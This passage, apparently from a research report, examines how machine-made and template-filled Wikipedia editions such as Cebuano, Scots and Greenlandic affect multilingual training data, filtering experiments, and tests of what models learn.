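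*Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) goes further and identifies languages with word pieces learned directly from Wikipedia. It presents the method as the only one available for 315 languages that a widely used older identifier does not cover. This claim seems too strong, given how many languages GlotLID recognizes. The method correctly identified 63.8% of the Inuktitut text. It is meant to start a collection of text, which can then supply examples for a better identifier. For Inuktitut, however, the word pieces would come from a Wikipedia edition in which machine translation probably affects most of the longer pages. The first collection would therefore favor web pages that resemble those translations, and the better identifier would then learn from that collection.

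Penedo and colleagues found an extreme case in Dagbani, which has about a million speakers and very little text online. Their software initially labeled two terabytes of web text as Dagbani, more than the finished German collection. Most of it was English and German. A filter that required at least two common Dagbani words on every page should have removed this text, but it removed very little because the word list came from Wikipedia and was full of English words.

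They traced the English words to articles that editors had copied from English Wikipedia to translate later, and to untranslated standard pages. They suspect that the same text also misled the identifier. To fix the list of common words, they removed notes and references from the articles, then dropped articles that were in the wrong script or that GlotLID labeled as English with more than 70% confidence. Filtering with the new list removed over 99% of the supposed Dagbani text. The same cleaning would have helped much less with Scots, because the identifier would probably have accepted the bad articles.

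### Wikipedia as the standard for good text

Builders also use Wikipedia to decide which pages in a language are good enough to keep. In CCNet's method, they train a small language model on an edition and measure how well it predicts each web page. The usual measure is called perplexity. For a page of *N* words, to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*).

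If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A page that resembles Wikipedia scores low and a page of gibberish scores high, so the builder keeps the pages with low scores. This test is sensible as long as the edition contains normal prose. If most of the edition is sentences about the area and height of islands, a Cebuano newspaper column will get a high score and a list of villages will get a very low one.

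FineWeb2, the web collection that Penedo and colleagues built, uses Wikipedia to help set its filters. The filters check such things as average word length and the share of lines that end without punctuation. Since these vary between languages, a program sets the limits separately for each language. One rule sets the limit at the value that would remove exactly 10% of the reference text, which is the language's Wikipedia edition if it has one. In an edition where a bot wrote nine-tenths of the articles, the bot's style would largely determine that limit.

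The researchers trained 207 models to compare ways of setting the limits, and Wikipedia was the best reference for two of their three groups of filters. This is good evidence for using a Wikipedia edition as the reference if its quality is reasonably good. But the nine languages they tested included Arabic, French and Swahili but not Cebuano, Waray or Scots, so the result may not hold where the reference text itself is poor.

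### Test questions from the same articles

Developers judge multilingual models partly with tests made from Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues list several, including MLQA, XQuAD and TyDiQA, in which a model answers questions about a passage, and WikiAnn, in which it picks out the names of people and places. Penedo and colleagues included MLQA, XQuAD and TyDiQA in the 84 tests that guided their choices for FineWeb2. They therefore relied partly on Wikipedia both to set their filters and to judge whether the filters worked.

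Some of these tests have errors. Tatariya and colleagues cite an earlier audit of WikiMatrix, a collection of matching sentences from Wikipedia editions in 86 languages. The auditors found outdated, incorrect or mislabeled language codes. Other researchers found similar faults in WikiAnn, especially for low-resource languages.

A test can also hide errors when its text comes from the same edition as the training data. If a builder sets aside a random tenth of the Cebuano articles for testing, almost every test article will closely resemble some of the training articles. A model that has memorized the template for island articles will predict a new one very well but may still be unable to continue an ordinary conversation. Removing near-duplicates before dividing the text helps with this, but not with the bad Scots, where a model that had learned the real language would score worse than one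 that had learned the teenager's version.

### Wikipedia's share in open collections

Builders of web collections can pick up Wikipedia without intending to, because its pages are on the web. The clearest figures come from FineWeb2, where sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia dominate 70% of the collections, mostly because of the Bible. When Penedo and colleagues separated the two, they found that Wikipedia supplied only a small fraction of the documents in most languages.

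These figures probably understate Wikipedia's share. The researchers counted pages on the websites of Wikipedia and three related projects. Many other sites republish Wikipedia articles, but those copies count as ordinary web pages. When the software finds several copies of an article, it keeps one, which may well come from another site.

FineWeb2 applies the same filters to Wikipedia as to other sites. It drops pages of fewer than 50 words, which would remove Pangasinan's 31-word stubs about regions but not the Cebuano article on Cayo Rabihorcado, which has 63 words of text. Deduplication, which comes before these filters, removes many template articles, but the software records how many copies each document had. After filtering, builders can use that number to decide how often to repeat the surviving copy, which can restore some of the weight of repeated text. A document appears up to ten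 times if its number of copies usually goes with good quality. Documents with very many copies usually appear once, because the filters reject so many of them. An article that a few other sites have copied could therefore gain weight, while one of a hundred thousand nearly identical stubs probably would not.

FineWeb2's Egyptian Arabic collection has about 345 million words. After dropping the shortest articles, Alshahrani and colleagues were left with about 736,000 from the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, averaging 100 words each, or some 74 million words in all. If FineWeb2 contained every one of these articles, they would make up about a fifth of the collection. The true share is probably lower, because deduplication would have removed many of the template articles.

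Collections made from web crawls may also contain only part of a large edition. MADLAD-400, a Google collection from 2023, had about 617,500 Cebuano documents before its final cleaning and 66,200 afterward. Even if all 617,500 had come from Wikipedia, they would be only a tenth of the Cebuano edition. The Wikipedia dump contains the whole edition, so builders who use web pages instead may be much less exposed to Lsjbot. The final cleaning removed about the same share of Māori documents and 98% of Luxembourgish ones, so the large Cebuano cut is not in itself evidence that the cleaning targeted bot articles.

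Newer collections cover more languages but do not necessarily avoid the problem. HPLT's second version covers 193 languages, up from 75. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a collection in more than 2,200 languages that combines new web pages with existing datasets, so any problems in those datasets can carry over. Its developers clean the text by removing documents that look unusual. This should remove a good deal of junk in most languages, but where most documents are template articles, it may remove the ones people wrote.

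### Does it still matter for the largest models?

These articles may have little effect on today's largest models. The Wikipedia text used to train mBERT came to about 12.6 billion tokens across all its languages. That would be a little over 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token training set, and a single small edition would be a tiny fraction of that. Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, but that text came from only 20 language editions, leaving out more than 300.

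Large models also transfer what they learn from one language to another. Nicholas and Bhatia explain that a model trained on many languages can do better in Hindi than one trained only on Hindi, because it applies patterns from languages with more text. If a model has learned from English that Canada has about 41 million inhabitants, a Greenlandic article that gives the number as 41 may do little harm.

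Conneau and colleagues trained separate models on the Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias and tested whether they could tell if one sentence followed from another. The models did about as well as models with no pretraining. The researchers concluded that a model like mBERT gets much of its ability in these languages from the other languages it is trained on, and that a model trained on one language alone usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn it. The Greenlandic edition had well under one megabyte. *mmBERT* reports that its model matched OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at classifying text in low-resource languages, even though it was trained on them only in the last phase.

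Wikipedia may not be to blame for every mistake a model makes in a small language, but its share of the text in that language is a better guide to its effect there than its share of the whole training set. Suppose a language has 20 million tokens of text, 15 million of them from Wikipedia. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, those articles make up 0.00015% of the total but 75% of the text in that language. Adding another trillion tokens of English would not change the 75%. Similarly, the Egyptian Arabic collection is about 0.015% of FineWeb2, but Wikipedia could account for up to a fifth of that collection.

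Through transfer, English text can teach a model facts and ways of reasoning that apply in any language, but not which suffix means "not" in Greenlandic or how a Scots verb changes after a plural noun. Related languages can help with grammar, though a model that relies too heavily on English will make the same kind of mistake found in the Scots articles. Nicholas and Bhatia point out that transfer can also bring in the wrong associations. In English, a dove suggests peace, but the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult.

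Most of the experiments that support the argument from scale test whether a model can understand or classify text. A model can do that with a rough knowledge of the language, much as an English speaker can follow the article on villages without having studied Scots. Writing the language correctly requires more thorough knowledge. If a model can learn a lot from a small amount of text late in training, as the *mmBERT* result suggests, it may also pick up the errors in that text quickly.

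The effect is therefore probably small for the model as a whole and for languages with plenty of other text. It could be large for the model's writing in a language where Wikipedia supplies much of the available text, particularly if the builder repeats that text many times in training.

### What laboratories do not disclose

Calculating an edition's weight in a particular model requires knowing whether the builder used it, the date of the dump, how much of the edition survived filtering, how much other text in the language was included, and how often the model saw each document. The date alone can make a large difference, as it does for Scots. The companies behind the largest commercial models generally do not publish this information. Nicholas and Bhatia urged companies to disclose which languages they use their models in, but that would not be enough to work out what the models learned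 from.

Open collections are much easier to check, because anyone can download the text and count the Wikipedia pages. But a builder may mix in other sources or change the proportions before training. A published recipe can also be wrong, as the two exponents reported for XLM-R show.

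## Filtering an edition and testing whether the model improves

Removing template articles and empty pages should improve an edition's text, but it also leaves less of it, and language models usually learn more from larger datasets. A dataset builder can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, but can test this directly by training the same model on the edition with and without filtering and comparing the results.

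### Why the test needs a random sample

Comparing only the raw and filtered editions can mislead. Suppose an edition has 10,000 articles, a filter keeps 4,000 of them, and the models trained on each version both score 60 out of 100. The 6,000 removed articles may be worthless, or any 4,000 articles could have been enough for this test, and the filter's selection didn't help.

A third model helps to settle this. The builder trains it on articles drawn at random from the raw edition, stopping when the sample is as large as the filtered edition. If this model also scores 60, the filter chose no better than chance. If it scores 50, the filter kept text that was better than average, and the quality made up for the lost quantity. In general,

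*filtered* − *raw* = (*filtered* − *random*) + (*random* − *raw*).

The filtered score minus the random score measures how much better the filter's selection is than a random one, and the random score minus the raw score measures the effect of having less text. In the example with a random score of 50, these differences are +10 and −10, so they cancel out.

The builder should match the random sample to the filtered set by word count, because filters mostly remove short articles. A random sample of 4,000 articles would include many stubs and so contain fewer words than the 4,000 that the filter kept.

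### Small models for one language at a time

Tatariya and colleagues ran this three-way test in about 50 languages, using the script filter and deduplication from their audit. For each language, they trained small encoders from scratch. Encoders are models that process text but do not generate it, and these had about 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on labeled examples, and tested them on SIB200, a task of sorting sentences into seven topics such as sports and health. The table shows some of the scores out of 100, averaged over five runs, with each edition's tier in the audit.

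| Edition | Tier | Raw | Filtered | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1 | 77 | 78 | 62 |
| Twi | 1 | 65 | 65 | 63 |
| Yorùbá | 3 | 70 | 69 | 52 |
| Acehnese | 3 | 27 | 15 | 23 |
| Tatar | 4 | 79 | 75 | 48 |
| Pangasinan | 4 | 45 | 48 | 35 |
| Waray | 4 | 48 | 49 | 46 |
| Cebuano | 4 | 39 | 51 | 28 |

In most languages, filtering changed the score by less than 5 points either way. Cebuano gained 12 points, which Tatariya and colleagues attribute largely to removing bot articles. Acehnese, a language of northern Sumatra, Indonesia, lost 12.

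The formula splits the Cebuano gain into +23 points for choosing better text and −11 for having less of it. Because the edition is so large, each model made only two passes through its training data, so the filtered model processed about a fifth as many articles as the raw one. It still did better, even though bots had written nearly all of the remaining articles too.

The Cebuano model's score of 51 is still poor. The Rundi model scored 50 after filtering, and the Rundi edition is so small that the researchers gave its model a vocabulary of about 1,400 words and word pieces, compared with 73,000 for Cebuano. For this purpose, training on millions of template articles in Cebuano therefore worked about as well as training on the tiny Rundi edition.

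Cebuano is also not typical of heavily filtered editions. Tatar, Māori and Meitei (a language of north-eastern India) are all in Tier 4, and they lost between 3 and 6 points. A builder who knows only that an edition is full of near-duplicates can't count on a gain from removing them.

Models trained on random samples scored much lower on average than those trained on the filtered editions, which Tatariya and colleagues take as confirmation that the filters removed poor text. But the gap is suspiciously large in Tier 1, where the raw and filtered models both averaged 61 and the random-sample models averaged 51. The filters removed little from these editions, so a random sample of the same size should contain nearly the whole edition, and a model trained on it should score about as well. Something else probably differed between the models. The researchers write that they sampled articles to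 match the filtered edition's size, but they don't specify whether they measured size in articles or words, and neither choice would obviously explain a 10-point drop. The comparison with random text is therefore weaker evidence for the filters than the averages suggest.

Three other tests, all in African languages, found little effect from filtering. On recognizing names, models trained on raw and filtered text both averaged 81. On sorting news articles by topic, the models trained on filtered text averaged 82 and those trained on raw text 80, but over half of this gain came from Oromo, where the raw-text score varied greatly between runs. On judging whether tweets were positive or negative, all three versions averaged 59.

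### Adapting a model that already knows other languages

Few developers would train a model from scratch on a tiny edition. They usually take a model already trained on many languages and continue its pretraining on text in the new language. Tatariya and colleagues did this with XLM-R for 29 languages that were not among the 100 in its original training.

On SIB200, XLM-R averaged 59 before the additional pretraining and about 66 after it, whether the text was raw or filtered, so using the edition mattered much more than filtering it. Filtering lowered the average by about a point in Tier 1 and raised it by about a point in Tiers 2 and 3. In Meitei, additional pretraining lowered the score from 54 to 38 with the raw edition and to 45 with the filtered one, although the results on the raw text varied by about 11 points between runs.

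The researchers also tried a harder test, Belebele, in which a model reads a passage and picks one of four answers to a question. They fine-tuned the models on English questions and tested them in 17 other languages. Models adapted with raw text averaged 25% accuracy, the same as guessing, while those adapted with filtered text averaged 30% and did better in 16 of the 17 languages.

This is weaker evidence for filtering than it seems, because the gains averaged about 5 points both in Tier 1, where the filters had removed little, and in the lower tiers, where they had removed much more. Shona, a Tier 1 edition, had the largest gain, 10 points. Cleaner text can hardly explain such a gain when most of the text was the same, so chance differences in training may have contributed. A random sample would have helped here too, but this experiment did not include one.

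### Why Acehnese loses in one experiment and gains in the other

The Acehnese edition had only about 13,000 articles, and deduplication removed 54% of them and 42% of the characters. The small model did worse with the filtered edition than with the raw one, but XLM-R did better, scoring 53 instead of 45.

Tatariya and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' prior training. The small model had to learn Acehnese entirely from the edition, so losing nearly half of the text hurt its performance, even if much of that text was repetitive. XLM-R had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including text in Indonesian, which is related to Acehnese, so it needed less new text and could benefit from cleaner text. XLM-R scored 41 before any adaptation to Acehnese, well above the best small model's 27.

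The numbers support this plausible explanation less well than they seem to. If the small model had suffered only from having less text, the random sample should have scored as low as the filtered edition, but it scored 23 and the filtered edition scored 15. By the formula, the smaller size caused only 4 of the 12 lost points, and something about the filtered version itself caused the other 8.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that splits words into pieces. The raw and random models shared a tokenizer built from the raw edition, while the filtered model had its own, built from the filtered text. Guessing among seven topics would score about 14, so the filtered model's score of 15 suggests that it had barely learned the task. Repeating the pretraining with a shared tokenizer would show whether the filter itself caused the low score.

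The 8-point gain with XLM-R is uncertain too, because its scores after training on the raw edition varied by about 13 points between runs. Adapting an existing model is probably safer than training one from scratch on a few thousand articles. The Acehnese results don't show how many articles an edition needs before filtering improves the model.

### One model for a hundred languages

In their last experiment, Tatariya and colleagues imitated Google's mBERT. They trained two encoders of about 100 million parameters on the 100 editions with the most articles, one on the raw text and one on the filtered text. They used Google's sampling exponent of about 0.7.

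Both models averaged 25 on Belebele, about what a model would score by guessing. The researchers note that editions in the lower tiers seemed to benefit more from filtering. But a model that is guessing will also score a few points higher in some languages and lower in others, so these results are very little evidence of whether the filters work.

The other test was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average score fell from 44 with raw text to 43 with filtered text. Scores fell in 11 of 15 languages, by at most 3 points, and rose only in Urdu. XNLI mostly covers languages with large, reasonably healthy editions, such as German, French and Russian, and leaves out Cebuano, Waray and Tatar. The small drop is a reason not to filter good editions too aggressively, but it doesn't show how filtering affects damaged ones.

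### What a test of encoders leaves out

All of these models were encoders. During pretraining, an encoder learns to fill in hidden words or word pieces from the text on both sides. For the small models, 40% of the words or pieces were hidden. The finished model turns a passage into numbers that a simple add-on can use to classify it. Chatbots instead use decoders, which generate text by predicting each next word from only the text before it.

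Tatariya and colleagues left out generative models for practical reasons. Existing ones have probably already been trained on Wikipedia. When the researchers continued training a DeepSeek model on Wikipedia text, it predicted the text well within the first few hundred steps, a sign that the text was already in its training data. Such models also did poorly in small languages and did not improve with the extra training. In addition, the usual tests of generative models rely on English instructions, which makes it harder to judge their ability in another language.

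The omission matters because sorting sentences by topic doesn't require good grammar. An encoder trained on many Cebuano template articles can learn which words go with rivers and which with beetles. A generator trained on the same articles might learn to write little except Lsjbot's sentences. Filtering could therefore matter much more for a chatbot than it did in these tests, but we can't tell from them how much more.

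The experiments also cover only the damage that the filters can detect. In 2020, Alabi and colleagues compared large, automatically collected text with curated text in Yorùbá and Twi, and noted that the Wikipedia editions in both languages were missing diacritics. Deduplication can't restore them, so the filtered Twi edition has the same fault as the raw one, and the models trained on each scored 65 on SIB200. Testing the effect of missing diacritics would require the same amount of properly written Twi text and a test that penalizes bad spelling.

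### Does quality matter more than quantity?

In an earlier study, *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing* (2023), Alshahrani and colleagues trained encoders and word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on articles written by people and on articles that were bot-made or template-translated. According to their later summary, the models trained on articles written by people did better. They concluded that good performance requires plenty of text written by people.

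This agrees with the Cebuano result. But the Arabic, Egyptian and Moroccan editions also differ greatly in size and in the variety of Arabic they use, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of authorship. Comparing the filtered text with a random sample of equal size from the same edition does that better.

Other researchers have found that text that people judge to be better does not necessarily produce better models. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024), van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues compared four collections of web text in 11 European languages. They hired two professional linguists per language to rate 200 paragraphs from each available collection, without telling them which collection a paragraph came from. The scale ran from text in the wrong language to text good enough to publish.

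They then continued training XLM-R on each collection in Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian, and combined Croatian and Serbian, and gave the resulting models four tests. The table compares the linguists' ratings with the models' ranks. Each language had six models, including the original XLM-R and one trained on all four collections, and a lower rank number is better.

| Collection | Usable paragraphs, according to linguists | Average rank of the models |
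|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |

The linguists rated OSCAR one of the two best collections, but its models ranked lowest of the four. Its small size probably explains part of this. OSCAR had 0.4 gigabytes of Slovenian text, compared with 11 in mC4, so the model went through it 96 times. When the researchers compared the models after a fifth of the training, before size could matter much, OSCAR did about as well as MaCoCu and mC4, but CC100 was still clearly ahead. The researchers concluded that quality as judged by people did not seem to play a significant role in how well the models did.

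They had followed the example of a 2022 study of Basque by Artetxe and colleagues. According to van Noord and colleagues, that study found no clear link between a model's performance and either the size or the quality of its training text. The result doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute over whether to collect more text or clean it.

These findings deserve weight, but they come from a different situation than that of a small Wikipedia. Most paragraphs in all four collections were usable, and the collections held hundreds of megabytes or more in each language. XLM-R had also already been trained on the languages, and its original training text was CC100, which may have given that collection an advantage. The linguists found the worst text in Maltese, where 164 of the 200 mC4 paragraphs were in the wrong language or no language. The researchers did not train a Maltese model, so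 they never tested the effect of training on text that bad.

They also trained only encoders, and suggest that quality may matter more for models that generate text. For Albanian and Icelandic, they used Google Translate to produce two of the four tests, so a model could do well on those without handling natural text.

Whether filtering helps or hurts a model can depend on the test. Tatariya and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which careful filtering improved a model's performance on standard tasks but made it more likely to produce toxic text. Builders therefore need to decide what they want from a model before they can say which version of the data is better.

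The experiments suggest that modest differences in quality matter little when a language has plenty of ordinary text, but that extreme repetition can harm a model, as in Cebuano. None of them tested the case that matters most for Scots or Greenlandic, which is a text-generating model trained mainly on broken language.

### When machine-translated text helps

Some researchers have deliberately trained models on machine translations and obtained good results. Their methods deserve a close look because these results may seem to contradict the warnings about uncorrected translations in small editions.

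Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained language models in Indonesian and Tamil. They used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in three sizes from 124 million to 774 million parameters. They trained some models only on native text, meaning text originally written in the language. They trained others on text translated from English, and then on a smaller amount of native text. The table gives the results for the largest models.

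| Test | Native text only | Translated text only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Indonesian toxic comments | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |

The models in the last column did well even though they were trained on much less native text: 1 billion tokens instead of 4.3 billion in Indonesian, and 2.5 billion instead of 5 billion in Tamil. In both languages, they also predicted unseen native text better than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. A builder with limited good text can therefore train a better model by starting with translations.

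Models trained only on translated text did poorly on grammar. The test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one and measures how often a model assigns the correct one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50. The Indonesian models scored between 47.6 and 50.5, so they had apparently learned nothing that this test could detect. Models trained on native text did only a little better, which suggests that the test was hard for models of this size. Additional native text improved grammar in both languages.

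Translated text was also a poor substitute for native text in recognizing toxic comments. Velasco and Roque attribute this to the cultural knowledge the task needs. For sentiment, however, they fine-tuned every model on translated examples, which may have favored models already trained on a lot of translated text.

They also tried simplifying the English before translating it, expecting easier sentences to produce fewer errors. The models became worse at predicting native text. Simplification had cut the number of different English words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million, and the researchers think this loss of variety caused the decline. Repetitive text can thus harm a model even when every sentence is correct, which fits what happened in Cebuano.

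In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, translating an English collection of about 100 billion tokens into nine languages and training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on the result. The model averaged 44.4 on Swahili tests, compared with 40.2 for a Google Gemma model twice its size. In Welsh it scored 38.7, against 37.1 for BritLLM, a larger model made with Welsh in mind.

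These comparisons are with models that other developers trained on different data. Wang and colleagues did not run the same comparison against an identical model trained on native Swahili or Welsh. Their results are good evidence that translated text can produce a competitive model where native text is scarce, but not that translated text is as good as native text.

Several things separate these projects from an unreviewed small Wikipedia:

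- **The source text.** Wang and colleagues translated FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that its makers had selected for their educational value. It also supplied half of the English text that Velasco and Roque used. Small editions often contain stubs, repeated templates and whatever articles someone happened to paste into a translator.
- **The translator.** Both teams chose one program and knew which languages it covered. Editors of a small Wikipedia may have used many tools over the years, including experimental ones.
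- **The scale.** Velasco and Roque trained on 2.9 billion tokens of translated Indonesian and 4.8 billion of translated Tamil. Random errors matter less when a model also sees the correct form thousands of times. The Greenlandic edition had only tens of thousands of words.
- **The mixture.** Velasco and Roque knew which text was translated, so they could train on it first and finish with native text. A Wikipedia dump mixes the two without reliable labels.

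Models can benefit from translation software that scores poorly. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, which runs from 0 to 100, the software that Velasco and Roque used scored 38.7 for Indonesian and only 4.6 for Tamil, yet the Tamil models still benefited. The measure may understate the quality of the Tamil translations because Tamil builds long words from many parts. The researchers did not separate the effect of translation quality from differences between the languages.

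Careful translation projects also make compromises. In *Fineweb-Edu-Ar* (2024), Alrashed, Khizbullin and Pugh describe translating FineWeb-Edu into Arabic, which produced 202 billion tokens and cost about $46,000. They compared 12 translation models on three short passages, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, and chose the best one they could afford. To save computing time, they cut the text into pieces of 200 tokens, even when this split a sentence. They did not train a model on the translated text and left open how useful it would be.

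The final step of the recipe, training on native text, is the hardest to copy for very small languages. Velasco and Roque called 1 billion tokens limited, but that is more than ten times the 74 million words kept from the Egyptian Arabic edition. A language whose only text is a few thousand doubtful Wikipedia articles has no comparable supply of native text to correct what a model learned from translations.

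### How strict to be when there is little text

A strict filter is a fairly safe choice for Cebuano, because deduplication still leaves about 1.2 million articles and the filtered edition produced the better model in the small-model test. A builder could reasonably try removing more, for example by limiting the number of articles from each template. But when Tatariya and colleagues also discarded articles by measures such as length, with limits set separately for each language, they found little gain beyond that from the script filter and deduplication.

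In Acehnese, the same settings leave about 6,000 articles, so each mistaken deletion removes a larger share of the data. The builder can start by removing empty pages and all but one copy of identical articles, since a second copy adds no new language. Near-duplicates need more care because they may contain names, words or whole sentences that appear nowhere else. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.85 to, say, 0.95 would keep more of them. The builder could also cut only the repeated sentences and keep the rest of each article.

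Training a small encoder takes little enough compute that a builder can test several levels of filtering strictness, comparing each with a random sample of equal size. Tatariya and colleagues trained theirs on a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train most models. All versions should share a tokenizer, and the builder should repeat the pretraining itself a few times to see how much the results vary by chance.

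If a model trained on the filtered version does better than one trained on the random sample but worse than one trained on the raw edition, the filter is keeping better text than chance would but removing too much, so the builder should loosen it. If the filtered version does worse than both, as happened in Acehnese, the builder should read what the filter deleted and check the training setup before using that filter. For a language with so little text, it also makes sense to run the comparison on an adapted model like XLM-R, since the builder would probably use one in practice.

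## Checking what models have learned: language, facts and values

The small models in the filtering experiments could sort sentences by topic but could not write them. Most people use language models as chatbots, which might write broken Scots, give the wrong height for a hill, or explain a local custom as a foreigner would. Checking for these faults requires speakers of the language, questions with known answers, and questions of opinion. A tester who finds a fault must then find its cause, because a model can write bad Cebuano for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia.

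### When one model scores another's writing

Speakers of small languages are hard to recruit, so researchers often use one language model to score another's writing. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares such scores with those of native speakers in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if they rank the texts in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, but only 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir, which could be due to chance.

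The model judges' average scores for the different models also covered a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for the speakers. For correct Bashkir, the judges scored a version of GPT-2, a design from 2019, slightly above the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite, by 2.66 to 2.56. The speakers gave YandexGPT 3.82 and GPT-2 only 2.33, so a developer who relied on the judges would have picked the model that wrote worse Bashkir.

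Language models can judge other models' output better when they have a correct answer to compare it with. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), three doctoral students rated how well 19 models translated figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the same translations using a reference translation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.57 among the students and 0.62 with Gemini included, so Gemini agreed with the students about as well as another student would have. Gemini was slightly stricter, rating 13 of the 19 models lower than the students did.

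In other settings, model judges are too generous. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that they favor answers in languages with less text. Its tests cover English and 22 other languages, such as Romanian and Vietnamese, all of which have far more text than Bashkir or Greenlandic. Testers therefore can't correct a judge's scores by a fixed amount, and they need speakers of the language to check at least a sample.

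### A high score in Arabic dialects

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, May 2026) seems to show that models write Egyptian Arabic better than one might expect, given that two accounts mass-produced most of the articles in that Wikipedia edition. For the study, 26 native speakers prepared about 3,500 short conversations in standard Arabic and in the dialects of 13 countries, including Egypt. Models then translated the standard versions into dialect. The table shows scores out of 5 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for the native speakers' own translations.

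| Criterion | Native speakers | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 4.13 | 4.92 | 0.78 |
| Fluency and grammar | 4.00 | 4.70 | 0.70 |
| Choice of words | 4.32 | 4.93 | 0.61 |
| Right dialect and region | 4.26 | 4.65 | 0.40 |
| Overall | 3.86 | 4.53 | 0.67 |

The judge was GPT-5 itself, and language models tend to rate their own writing more highly. The researchers had also asked the native speakers to avoid literal translation and write what people would really say, and GPT-5 may have counted this as a loss of meaning when comparing each line with the original. GPT-5's lead was largest for meaning and smallest for dialect, which fits that explanation. Al Kautsar and colleagues compared a sample of the meaning and fluency scores with human ratings and found adequate agreement, though with some noticeable differences.

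In another test, they asked models to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect and judged the replies with the language identifier GlotLID rather than with GPT-5. GlotLID recognized the right dialect in 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It probably misidentified some replies, since neighboring dialects overlap and it recognized only 72% of GPT-5's standard Arabic as standard. These results suggest that GPT-5 writes convincing colloquial Arabic, but often not in the requested country's dialect.

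All these scores are averages over 13 countries, so none of them measures Egyptian Arabic alone. Even an excellent score for Egyptian Arabic would be weak evidence about the effect of its Wikipedia edition, because people write a great deal of Egyptian Arabic elsewhere. Wikipedia could account for at most about a fifth of the Egyptian Arabic text in FineWeb2, and the rest can offset the effect of a bad Wikipedia edition. Greenlandic and Scots have much less text from other sources.

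### Tracing a language error to Wikipedia

*FilBench* (2025), a set of tests for Philippine languages, found that models sometimes treated short Cebuano sentences as Filipino, the national language, which is based on Tagalog. For example, *aso* means "smoke" in Cebuano but "dog" in Tagalog. The mix-ups occurred both in general multilingual models and in models made for Southeast Asia, including one with 70 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that the two languages are so similar that models have trouble keeping them apart, especially with so little Cebuano in their training data. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

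When a model gives "dog" as the meaning of the Cebuano word *aso* ("smoke"), the error comes from Tagalog, not from Lsjbot. But Lsjbot may have contributed indirectly. A model whose Cebuano training text is mainly articles on islands and beetles has had few examples of everyday words like *aso* in ordinary sentences, so it has little evidence against the Tagalog meaning.

Mistakes peculiar to one edition would be better evidence, such as Lsjbot's use of *kin* for *kini* and its description of populations as *medyo hilabihan* ("fairly excessive"). A tester could have a model write several hundred Cebuano passages and compare how often these phrases appear there and in Cebuano text from outside Wikipedia. If the model used them much more often than other writers do, it very likely learned them from the bot. Lsjbot also puts *kaayo* ("very") before the adjective, but this would be a poor choice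 of phrase to count because a model could pick up the same word order from English.

The same method would work for Scots spellings such as *veelage*. Greenlandic is harder because most of its meaningless words appear only once. A Greenlandic speaker could mark the nonexistent words in a model's writing, and a program could search for them in an old Wikipedia dump. The comparison text would first have to exclude copies of the articles from other websites, or the errors would look like common usage.

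### What a model can learn from places and species

An edition full of template articles contains facts. From the Cebuano edition, a model could learn which province Cayo Rabihorcado is in, how large the island is, and which family a beetle belongs to. It could learn much less about history, law or medicine, because Lsjbot wrote about things listed in databases. The articles on places also leave out most of what a resident would mention, such as what people there do for a living.

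A model is more likely to remember a claim that appears in several places in its training data than one that appears only once, whether or not the claim is true. Lsjbot used the GeoNames database to write articles on places for the Cebuano and Swedish Wikipedias, so a wrong height in GeoNames could appear in both, as well as on any other website that uses the database. The copies would look like independent confirmation, although they all come from one record.

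Suppose the record for a small hill gives its height as 900 meters instead of 90, and Lsjbot puts that number into an article. Deduplication may well keep the article because the hill's name and figures differ from those of other hills. The model then trains on it, perhaps several times if the builder repeats text in small languages. If a user asks how high the hill is and the training data contains no other figure, the model's most likely answer is 900 meters.

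The same error would do little harm in an article on a famous subject. The Greenlandic article on Canada gave its population as 41, but correct figures are abundant in other languages. Stubs are therefore most likely to mislead a model about obscure subjects, where users are also least able to notice errors. A chatbot that searches the web could find the wrong height without having trained on it, so a tester should switch off web search before asking.

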